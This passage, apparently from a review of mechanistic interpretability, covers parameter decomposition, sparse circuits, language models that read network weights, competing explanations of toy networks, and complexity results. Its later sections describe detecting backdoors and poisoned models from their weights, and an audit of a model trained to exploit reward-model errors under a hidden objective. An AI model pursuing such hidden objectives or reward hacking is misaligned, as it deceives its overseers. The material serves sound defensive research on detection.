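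A part with an importance of 1 therefore always stays in, while one with an importance of 0 may be anywhere from fully present to absent. The parts need to be removed in varying combinations because their effects can cancel. If one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a method that removes all the "unimportant" parts together could miss that the network uses them. Removing only one changes the output, which shows that the part was wrongly labelled unimportant.

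### A whole language model in pieces

Researchers had applied these methods only to toy networks and to a single layer of the language model GPT-2 small before Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version to a complete, if small, language model. It had four layers and 67 million parameters. Random removals can miss the few combinations that do the most damage, so the new version also searches for them. Training minimises a sum of five terms:

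cost = β1·(error under the worst removals found) + β2·(error under random removals) + β3·(total importance) + β4·(frequency of use) + β5·(leftover)

The β values set how much each term counts. The frequency term makes the method less likely to merge two unrelated jobs into one part. The leftover is the difference between the real weights and the sum of the parts.

The decomposition covered the model's 24 main weight matrices, leaving out those that convert tokens into activations and back. It had room for 38,912 parts but used only about 10,000, and a typical token needed 205 of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times as much room, the number of parts in use hardly changed, whereas the transcoders they trained for comparison kept filling the extra room with ever narrower features. The decomposition's stability is encouraging because the size of an explanation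 should depend on the network, not on how many parts the researcher allowed.

Parameter decomposition can also explain attention patterns, which attribution graphs copy from the original model without explaining. The score that an attention layer gives to an earlier token is a sum of contributions from pairs of parts, one that reads the current token and one that reads the earlier token. For example, a part that responds to "is" and similar verbs pairs with one that responds to "there" and "it". Another pair makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. Researchers had tended to credit this behaviour to a single attention head, one of several parallel units in the layer, but this pair was spread over several heads. Removing the part of this pair that reads the current token sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the other parts of that kind had very little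 effect.

The decomposition is much less successful as a full account of the model. With only the parts that had any importance for each token, the predictions were about as good as the original model's had been after 12% of its training. A search for damaging removals made the predictions differ from the original's by 0.8 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160, on a standard measure where 0 means no difference. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such removals wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but a gap this large means that many parts the method calls unimportant do matter in some combinations.

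Parameter decomposition gave better predictions than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method was trained in its usual way, but it had no clear advantage when the two methods had matching training goals.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since applied parameter decomposition to larger models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 8B has 8 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, but it is still far smaller than the leading commercial models.

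Parameter decomposition needs text as well as the model's parameters. The training runs the model on text to find out which parts matter, and researchers label a part by looking at the passages that need it. If a backdoor's trigger never appeared in that text, the backdoor's weights would still be included in the sum of the parts, which a transcoder doesn't guarantee. But no passage would need those weights, so nothing would push the method to group them into a separate part, and researchers would have no passages showing what they did.

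### Networks with few connections

Researchers at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of interpreting it. In November 2025 they reported training language models in which only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in these models takes input from just a few entries of the residual stream, rather than from all of them as in an ordinary model, so a person can trace its connections by hand.

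One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. First, one neuron detects a quotation mark, while another records whether it is single or double. Then an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for verb agreement in an ordinary model, and their list didn't include the connections. The tasks are different, so the comparison is rough.

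The team also found a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested. Studying how it worked let them design inputs that fooled the model. Predicting mistakes nobody has yet seen is a harder test of an explanation than fitting behaviour already observed.

Among models of the same size, those with fewer nonzero weights are easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models can be both easier to understand and better at prediction, but nobody had kept the circuits this readable beyond some tens of millions of parameters. ART has a similar tradeoff, since its rules are readable but the network grows on difficult data. A circuit in a sparse model also explains only that model, and an ordinary model may close its strings in some other way.

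### Training a language model to read weights

Even a sparse network has far more weights than anyone wants to inspect, so some researchers have used a language model to read them. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to take another network's weights directly as input. Those networks were tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights, which sorted sequences of four tokens into ten classes.

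Kabra and colleagues first had a language model work out what a tiny network would do with a given input. When it had to produce the result of a whole MLP block in one step, its accuracy stayed at 45%. The block adds its result to its own input, and a guess based on the input alone is right 45% of the time. The language model was making that guess without using the weights. The team then had it do only the multiplications by weights, in five separate passes, and used ordinary code for everything else. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. A few lines of code could do those multiplications perfectly, so the result shows only that a language model can take in weights and use them.

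In the second task, the model answered questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" about networks with harmless oddities. Kabra and colleagues then tested it on networks with backdoors, which it had never seen in training. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and compared it with a fixed formula based on the sizes of certain attention weights:

| Type of backdoor | Language model | Fixed formula |
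|---|---|---|
| Standard, trigger in the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Designed to evade the formula | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Weak, to leave fainter traces | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger in the last position, mostly bypassing attention | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The formula beats the language model on the attack it suits best but performs at about chance on two others, while the language model does reasonably well on all four. An inspector who doesn't know which attack was used would prefer the language model. But its false alarms are a problem. In a separate test on standard backdoors alone, the setting that caught 94% of backdoored networks also flagged 20% of clean ones. At those rates, if 10 networks in every 1,000 had a backdoor, an inspector would catch nine or ten and wrongly suspect 198.

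The model also detects signs that tend to accompany a backdoor, without working out what the backdoor does. Kabra and colleagues started the second task from the model that had learned to calculate with weights, expecting that skill to help. It scored 0.73 overall, against 0.81 for a model without that starting point, although it did better on the standard attack. Diagnosing a network from the general look of its weights seems to be a different skill from following what they compute.

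### Reading without special training

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could read and write the weights of small networks without any such training. They called this weight-space programming. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days checking the claims at the Alan Turing Institute in London and reported the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They showed Astra the weights of networks trained to play simple video games, and it named the right game in all 12 attempts. When they shuffled the weights, it did no better than chance.

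Much of the answer is in the first layer. These networks receive the game as a grid of 100 cells, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. If a kind of object never appears in some cell, training never changes the weights from that input, and they stay small. A plot of the first-layer weight sizes therefore roughly maps the game. In Breakout, the player's bar shows up as a row along the bottom, which a person can spot as easily as Astra can.

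Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games, one of them a version of Whac-A-Mole. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. An earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six, which is good evidence that it was reading the weights and not guessing. But it thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the action that otherwise does nothing. In another game, Astra described the layout almost perfectly but never noticed that a ship was firing the objects the player had to dodge. An object's position is visible in the first layer, but what happens to the object depends on how the layers work together.

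Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar pattern with a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed gave the model every weight of some image-recognition networks as plain text, about 125,000 weights per network, and no calculator. Some of its deductions were impressive. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after three updates. It based this on a set of stored values that start at 1 and shrink by about a tenth with each update. These values were near 0.73, or 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9.

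The model also identified CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small pictures in ten classes, and correctly named all ten outputs. To find out how, Ahmed reordered the outputs of one of these networks, moving the vehicles to positions that usually belong to animals. The model still grouped those four outputs together, but it labelled the outputs according to the usual order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. It mistook the car and truck outputs for deer and horses. In a network that classified satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy, it found a feature that responds to green and correctly traced it to the output for trees, but labelled that output "frog".

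Most of these tests ran only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand within one answer may be beyond any reader. Still, the test with reordered outputs shows that even a better reader could not find the name "truck" in the weights, because it isn't stored in the network. The weights determine which pictures switch on output 9, and people keep the names of the outputs in a separate list. A reader could in principle work out from the weights that output 9 responds to large boxy shapes with wheels, but only by tracing it back through every layer to the pixels.

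Successful readings of weights usually rely on information from outside the network. Fuzzy ARTMAP's weights give a range of 0.2 to 0.5, which people can read as an age range because they know which input is age. Nanda and colleagues saw waves in the weights because they ordered the 113 tokens by the numbers they stand for. What a network has learned therefore depends partly on its weights, which determine the function from inputs to outputs, and partly on what those inputs and outputs stand for in the world.

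### Programs in disguise

Some networks are much easier to read. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra, a language model, to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, without any training. Only about 4% of the weights were nonzero. The team then gave the weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each for an equivalent program, without letting them run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The models also agreed that two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the player's bar to that spot. When they weren't told that the network played a game, both models still produced accurate programs and inferred that the inputs formed a grid, and Opus identified the ball and the bar.

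This is as complete a success as reading weights could have, in sharp contrast to the confusion over moles. The difference probably comes from how the networks were made. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) hypothesizes that when language models write weights, they first work out a set of rules and then express them as a network. The paper found the same signs in transformers that other researchers' models had written for language tasks. In 21 of them, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Goworek and colleagues note that a network trained in the usual way, by contrast, has hardly any zeros.

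Some tasks may have no short set of rules to recover. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Astra combined detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and the network got about 50% right. Comparing each picture with the average picture of each digit gets 82%, and training the same architecture gets 97%. Whatever the trained network has learned beyond strokes and loops may be many small adjustments, in which case even a reader who understood every weight would need a long explanation to describe them.

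Reading a network well enough to repair it is harder still. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, fixing and writing weights, found that language models could write working networks from scratch but could not correct a fault precisely enough to avoid damaging something else. The models therefore fall short of Gurushankar and Grover's test of understanding, which requires producing a new behaviour with as few changes as possible.

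### Looking for a planted fault

Goworek and colleagues also tried to find a backdoor that nobody knows how to trigger, the task that most attracts people who worry about safety to studying weights. They trained small language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some so that a keyword made them produce gibberish. Astra received the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text and had to identify the poisoned one without running any code.

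When the poison was mixed in throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 attempts. When it came in a short burst of extra training at the end, Astra chose correctly in 7 of 10, and guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in six. A harder test used adapters, which are small sets of weights that change how a model behaves. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 cases. It did no better than chance when the malicious adapter acted only on a hidden keyword.

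Astra never found a keyword or described what a poisoned model would do. In the 10 successful cases, its evidence was that training had clearly changed the weights of some very rare tokens. This was a real clue, but Astra mistook the tokens for the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish, which drew on the model's whole vocabulary.

In the small network at the start of this section, the weight of 100 stood out from twelve much smaller ones. The extra training in the harder case changed all the weights slightly, so no single weight stood out to a reader comparing the two models.

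## Whether one network has one correct explanation

Two language models wrote programs from the weights of a Breakout network. The programs matched all of the network's moves but may have reached them by different steps. The third premise, faithfulness, concerns these steps. Researchers test it by intervening on the network and checking whether it responds as the explanation predicts, and more than one explanation of the same network can pass this test.

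### Interfering with the network

One way to interfere is ablation. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while the rest of the network carries activations from a different input. They add that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve, partly because many behaviours have several pathways that can substitute for one another.

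Suppose the output of the nine-weight network counts as "on" when it is above 0.5, and someone adds an exact copy of h2, with the same weight of −2 to the output. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, which is still off. Removing either copy brings the output to 0, which is also off. Anyone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that neither copy matters, but removing both raises the output to 2, which is wrongly on.

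Swapping activations tests an explanation's individual steps. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one activation with its value from another input, and computes the rest of the network from there. In the original network, with only x1 on, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. When both inputs are on, h2 is 1, so the researcher copies that value into the first run. If h2 signals "both are on" and cancels the count, the output should fall to 1 − 2 = −1, and it does. Researchers report the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. The experiment that put California into a sentence about Dallas was a test of this kind. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed the general theory behind these tests, called causal abstraction, which matches interventions on a network with interventions on a simpler algorithm.

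Passing a swap test shows that a part plays the role the explanation gives it, but only for the swaps tried and the standard applied to the output. For example, h1 could be labeled "the number of inputs that are on" or "at least one input is on". When both inputs are on, h1 is 2, and putting that value into the run with only x1 on changes the output to 2. The counting label predicts 2, while "at least one" predicts 1. If the output is judged only as on or off, however, both predictions are right, and the same is true of every other swap between h1 and h2. More explanations therefore pass under a looser standard for the output.

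### Different weights, same answers

Some of the variety is harmless. For example, doubling the weights and the bias into h1 and halving its weight to the output from 1 to 0.5 changes h1's label from "the count" to "twice the count", but leaves every answer the same. With both inputs on, h1 is 4 instead of 2, but it still contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. Any positive factor works if the output weight is divided by the same factor, because ReLU scales its output along with its input. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore compute the same function in the same way.

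The size of a single weight can mislead for the same reason. The unit with a hidden behaviour, h3, was easy to spot because its outgoing weight was 100. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves its harmful effect exactly the same, but no weight or bias is then larger than 20.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem. Re-expressing a circuit's intermediate values in new combinations, and adjusting the later steps to match, produces a different circuit with the same behaviour. So does adding a variable that contributes nothing. In the lobster simulations, it was unclear which of many workable settings an animal had. An artificial network's settings are known, but several explanations may still fit them.

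### Counting explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough for them to list every candidate. They used the two approaches researchers usually take. One finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that could carry out its steps.

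In a network trained on "exclusive or", the function the nine-weight network computes, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. When they started from an algorithm instead, they found 159 perfect ways to map it onto the network.

The network with a duplicated h2 illustrates how such numbers can arise. It has three perfect circuits, since h1 can work with either copy or with both. Labels multiply the number of explanations, because h2 could stand for "both are on" when it is 1 or "not both" when it is 0. The choice of label matters no more than doubling a weight, but the choice of circuit matters more because the circuits include different parts of the network.

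Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks that compute true-or-false functions and counted every explanation that met the usual criteria. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But larger networks in their experiments had many more valid explanations, and language models can also have more than one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using varied inputs, and found circuits with different structures that did the same job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took the kind of neuron groups that a demonstration would present as responsible for an answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

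### Why almost any algorithm can fit

In large networks, a step of an algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons. To test a proposed algorithm, researchers therefore translate a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, swap some entries of that list, and translate back. Most allow only linear translations, which amount to rotating the axes along which they measure the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this limit, any algorithm that gives the right outputs will pass the swap test perfectly on any network that does the task.

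Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as all strings of text do.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

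The nine-weight network violates the assumption about lost information, and this rules out at least one false explanation, the student's claim that the network checks separately whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is. h1 and h2 have the same values in both cases, so no translation can recover those two checks from them.

We can now add a unit that equals 0.001 times x1 and give it a weight of 0 to the output. The unit doesn't affect the output, but each of the four inputs now produces its own pattern of activations. A translation can therefore work as a lookup table that identifies the input from its pattern and reports the student's two checks. When a researcher switches one of the checks, the table finds a pattern that leads to the output the student expects and writes it into the layer. The student's account passes every swap, even though it relies on a unit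 that doesn't affect the output, and the table computes the checks that the test attributes to the network.

Training a translation can produce one that behaves much like such a table. Sutter and colleagues used a standard language task in which the model must name the person who receives something. For example, after a sentence about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet with a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. These untrained models could not do the task, so the experiments went beyond what the theorem covers.

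The experimental results were a little less permissive than the theory. In another task, a small network had to judge whether the items were equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both. One candidate algorithm copied the first item and worked out the rest. It scored about 50% with every kind of translation, although further experiments suggested that a larger translation might have made it fit.

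### A dispute about shuffles

These results concern what could happen if researchers accepted any explanation that passed. In at least one case, different teams have actually published different explanations of the same kind of network.

The network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the order of the two matters. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, in which any two members combine to give another member. Addition with remainders is another example.

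*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the network through representations. A representation assigns each shuffle a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined shuffle. The simplest one uses a single number, 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of two-card swaps and −1 for an odd number. Two odd shuffles make an even one, as −1 × −1 = 1. Larger tables carry more information, and the most important representation in this network used four-by-four tables.

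On this account, the network turns both inputs into tables and multiplies them. It then checks each possible answer by multiplying the result by the table that undoes that answer. For the right answer everything cancels, so no card moves and the numbers on the diagonal of the final table have their highest possible sum.

The evidence for the account looked strong. Two patterns it predicted explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only those patterns cut the loss by 70%, while removing both raised it from about 0.000002 to 7.60, worse than random guessing. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the multiplied tables almost exactly from the activations.

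Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the network doesn't multiply tables, except for the single numbers that represent odd and even shuffles. They found neurons that track simpler facts, such as whether the fifth card ends up in first place. All the shuffles that put it there form a coset, one of the equal-sized sets into which a group divides.

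One of their neurons works as follows. Let i be the place where the opening shuffle puts the fifth card, and let j be the place from which the next shuffle takes the card that it moves to the front. The neuron receives 2i − 6 from one shuffle and 6 − 2j from the other, so the sum is 2(i − j). This is 0 exactly when i and j match, which means that the fifth card ends up in first place:

| i | j | Sum | After ReLU | Fifth card ends up first? |
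|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 | No |

If the neuron is active, the fifth card certainly isn't first. If the neuron is inactive, the card may or may not be first, so other neurons with reversed signs cover the remaining cases. With enough neurons for other cards and places, the network can rule out every answer except the right one.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks and removed the neurons that didn't follow any coset pattern. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of them. Their account also led them to predict that a function that keeps the size of negative sums would work better than ReLU, because each neuron loses half its information when ReLU turns negative sums into 0. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, without retraining, the loss fell. The representation account gives no reason to expect this.

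They could also explain why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. A network that counts how many cosets two shuffles share produces scores that correlate with the diagonal sums, even if it never multiplies a table.

### The account that corrected both

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described real properties of single neurons but had not explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step, where the multiplication was supposed to happen, as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not specified the exact numbers. Many choices of numbers cancel when the fifth card ends up first, but some also nearly cancel when it doesn't, which would make the network unreliable.

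The earlier explanations left out a set of points. With four cards, the tables can describe the turns and reflections that map a tetrahedron's four corners onto one another. With five cards, they rearrange five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found that each neuron's weights come from a pair of these points, and that a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. The weights look like parts of a representation because the tables move the points, and they are constant on cosets because all shuffles that send a point to the same place give the same number.

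The new account explains why networks learned one representation much more often than another with tables of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The more common one needs five points and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that they knew the coset account could not fit, and got similar results. They concluded that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it.

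They therefore used a stricter test. A good explanation should yield a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network in less time than it takes to measure the accuracy on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The program must allow for every way the real weights depart from the explanation, so a vague explanation guarantees nothing. Across 100 networks, trying every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, and the program based on the points took 0.75. That program guaranteed an accuracy near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. The coset account never gave a guarantee above 0%, although Wu and colleagues concede that their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

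Inspection showed that many of the networks with no guarantee departed from the explanation. Some lacked certain pairs of points, for example. Closer study thus favoured one of the competing explanations, but also showed that it held for only about half the networks trained on the task.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum, vary in a similar way. The one that Nanda and colleagues analyzed adds angles, as a clock does. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a slight change in architecture leads to a different method. They held the network's attention constant, so it could no longer use attention to multiply the two inputs. The network still placed the numbers around a circle, but then it took the midpoint between the two inputs.

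On a clock face, the points halfway between 2 and 4 and halfway between 1 and 5 both lie in the direction of 3. The point halfway between 9 and 9 is 9 itself, on the opposite side, and 9 + 9 is 18, or 6 after subtracting 12. All three pairs sum to 6, and their halfway points lie on the line through 3 and 9. Every other sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the halfway point. The areas nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

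With w as before, the two methods give these scores to a possible answer c:

clock = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. For three pairs on the clock face that all add up to 6, the right answer gets these scores from a single circle:

| Inputs | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
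| 12 and 6 | 1 | 0 |

Two numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet, so the pizza method cannot distinguish the sums of such pairs. The real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different spacings.

Researchers can tell the methods apart by the pattern in the table. In the network with constant attention, the right answer's score depended on the distance between the inputs. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores on each of its main circles, while the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a fair but imperfect fit.

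Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the strength of attention. Weak attention produced pizzas and strong attention produced clocks, with a fairly sharp change between them that came at a higher strength in wider networks. Some networks may combine the methods, with a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had cleanly circular arrangements.

The clock and the pizza can count as two explanations or one, depending on the level of detail. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) locates the difference in a single step, where the pizza adds the inputs' positions and the clock multiplies them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only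 whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Sun and Toneva observe that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and they propose to test whether two networks share the same interpretation.

### Ways to narrow the choice

To avoid accepting every explanation, researchers can restrict the translations they use. As the largest Pythia model in the experiments learned to name the right person, the score with linear translations rose along with its performance, while the most flexible translation scored almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that linear translations reveal something the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally, and there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Linearity may also be too weak a restriction. *On the Identifiability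 of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that very different directions had nearly the same effect when added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Identifying a unique direction required extra assumptions, such as sparsity.

Fuzzy ARTMAP leaves no freedom in how weights are translated into ranges, because its designers fixed the translation before any training. Nobody has to fit one afterwards, so a flexible translation can't supply an answer that the network lacks.

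Preferring the simplest explanation does not always leave only one. In the network with two copies of h2, each of the smallest circuits uses h1 and one copy of h2. Because the copies are identical, these circuits are equally simple by any measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two smallest explanations. It also points out that many incompatible circuits in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues were both faithful and minimal. In larger networks, finding the smallest circuit may take an impractical amount of computing.

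Testing whether an explanation predicts new cases is a better filter. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, apparently because it had memorised the training names. In other experiments, though, their flexible translations worked on new inputs, so this filter also lets some doubtful explanations through. It works best when an explanation predicts something surprising, as the coset account did with the absolute value.

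Another response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable as long as the explanation suits the purpose. For example, a circuit with either copy of h2 is enough to predict the on/off answers of the network that has two copies. But someone who wants to stop that network from cancelling the count has to know about both copies, because removing only one doesn't change any answer.

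## Whether people can use an explanation of a large network

The fourth premise, that the account is short enough for people to use, can fail in two ways. The shortest faithful account may be too long to read, or a short one may exist but take too long to find. The first is a risk because a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model depends on 286,000 neurons. On the second, computer scientists have proved several results about how hard the search is. Since 2025, interpretability teams have also been testing whether their existing, incomplete explanations are useful.

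### Short reasons that are hard to find

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal where a program can reject papers. An author asks why the program rejected hers, and the editor replies that it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it mattered. This is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one of its values makes it insufficient.

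Suppose a network has three on/off inputs and outputs 1 if x1 is on, or if x2 and x3 are both on. With all three on, "x1 is on" is a minimal sufficient reason for the output. "x2 and x3 are on" is also minimal, though longer. "x1 and x2 are on" is sufficient but not minimal, because x1 is enough without x2. The nine-weight network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Changing either input changes the output, so every sufficient reason has to list both.

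The obvious way to check a proposed reason is to try every combination of the inputs it leaves out. If a network has 40 on/off inputs and the reason fixes 10 of them, the other 30 have more than a billion combinations. Each additional free input doubles that number.

For a single unit, there is a quick way to find inputs that are sufficient for its answer. Suppose a unit comes on when 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 is at least 3, and all three inputs are on. Fixing x1 alone guarantees a total of at least 3, so "x1 is on" is sufficient. A program can fix the inputs that support the answer in order of their weights, largest first, and stop when the others can no longer change it. This method doesn't work with a hidden layer, because the same input may both raise and lower the output. In the nine-weight network, x1 raises the output through h1 and lowers it through h2.

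Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer such questions about a single unit, a network of ReLU units, and a decision diagram, which is a slightly more general form of decision tree.

| Question | Decision diagram | Single unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to this input that changes the output? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
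| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Quick | Harder still |
| If these values stay fixed, how many inputs give an output of 1? | Quick | Hard | Hard |

"Quick" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no method is quick for every model of that kind, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a ReLU network is harder still, because a program has to search among candidates that are each hard to check.

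The table supports the common belief that deep networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models, but it doesn't rank trees against linear models, since each is easier for one of the questions. Another result suggests that deeper networks are harder to interpret than shallow ones. Most researchers relate interpretability to human understanding, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of it.

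Those questions concern inputs, but researchers usually look for circuits inside the network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) found in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many natural questions about circuits in ReLU networks are computationally hard. Many stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer would do. Some more modest questions can be answered quickly. For example, a program can remove units one at a time until the behaviour breaks. The circuit just before that point still works and contains at least one necessary unit, but it may also contain many unnecessary ones.

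These are all worst-case results. They imply that no fast method would work on every network, but they don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Engineers routinely solve large scheduling and chip-design problems in the same hard classes, because the problems that arise in practice have structure that the worst cases lack. Trained networks may also have helpful structure, but nobody has proved it, and a method that usually works may fail without warning.

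The results also concern how easily a computer can find an explanation, not whether a person can use it. A program might quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for classifying a picture as a seven, but that reason might be a list of 300 pixels, which a person may struggle to understand.

### Better explanations, shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much computation an explanation of a network saves when proving the network's accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove that each network reached at least a certain accuracy. This can always be proved by running the network on every possible list and counting the right answers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. The proof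 gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network works.

An explanation makes a shorter proof possible. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to, so given the list 3, 50, 12, 7, the network attends mostly to 50 and outputs it. Someone who knows this doesn't need to run the network on every list whose largest number is 50. It may be enough to check the hardest lists, such as those with several 49s, and show that the others are easier.

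The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network but tended to guarantee a lower accuracy. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees. Wu and colleagues applied the same idea in the programs they used to compare accounts of card-shuffling networks.

The main obstacle was the small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covered. Suppose an explanation shows that the right answer leads by 1 point, but 100 unexplained terms can each change that lead by up to 0.02. In practice, most of them would cancel, and the total might be about 0.2. But a proof that doesn't examine the terms together must allow for all of them reducing the lead, by a total of 2 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound as a proof follows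 them through the network. A language model has far more layers and weights, so its unexplained terms would have many more chances to add up.

### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditor may only need to find one thing that is wrong, whereas a proof covers every input. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that this training had never rewarded. Its hidden objective was to do whatever reward models would score highly, according to what it had learned.

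Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using between them sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The result shows that auditors with inside access can find a planted objective, but not how much interpretability helped. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. A text search could lead to the answer without anyone looking inside the network. Outside auditors seldom get a developer's training data.

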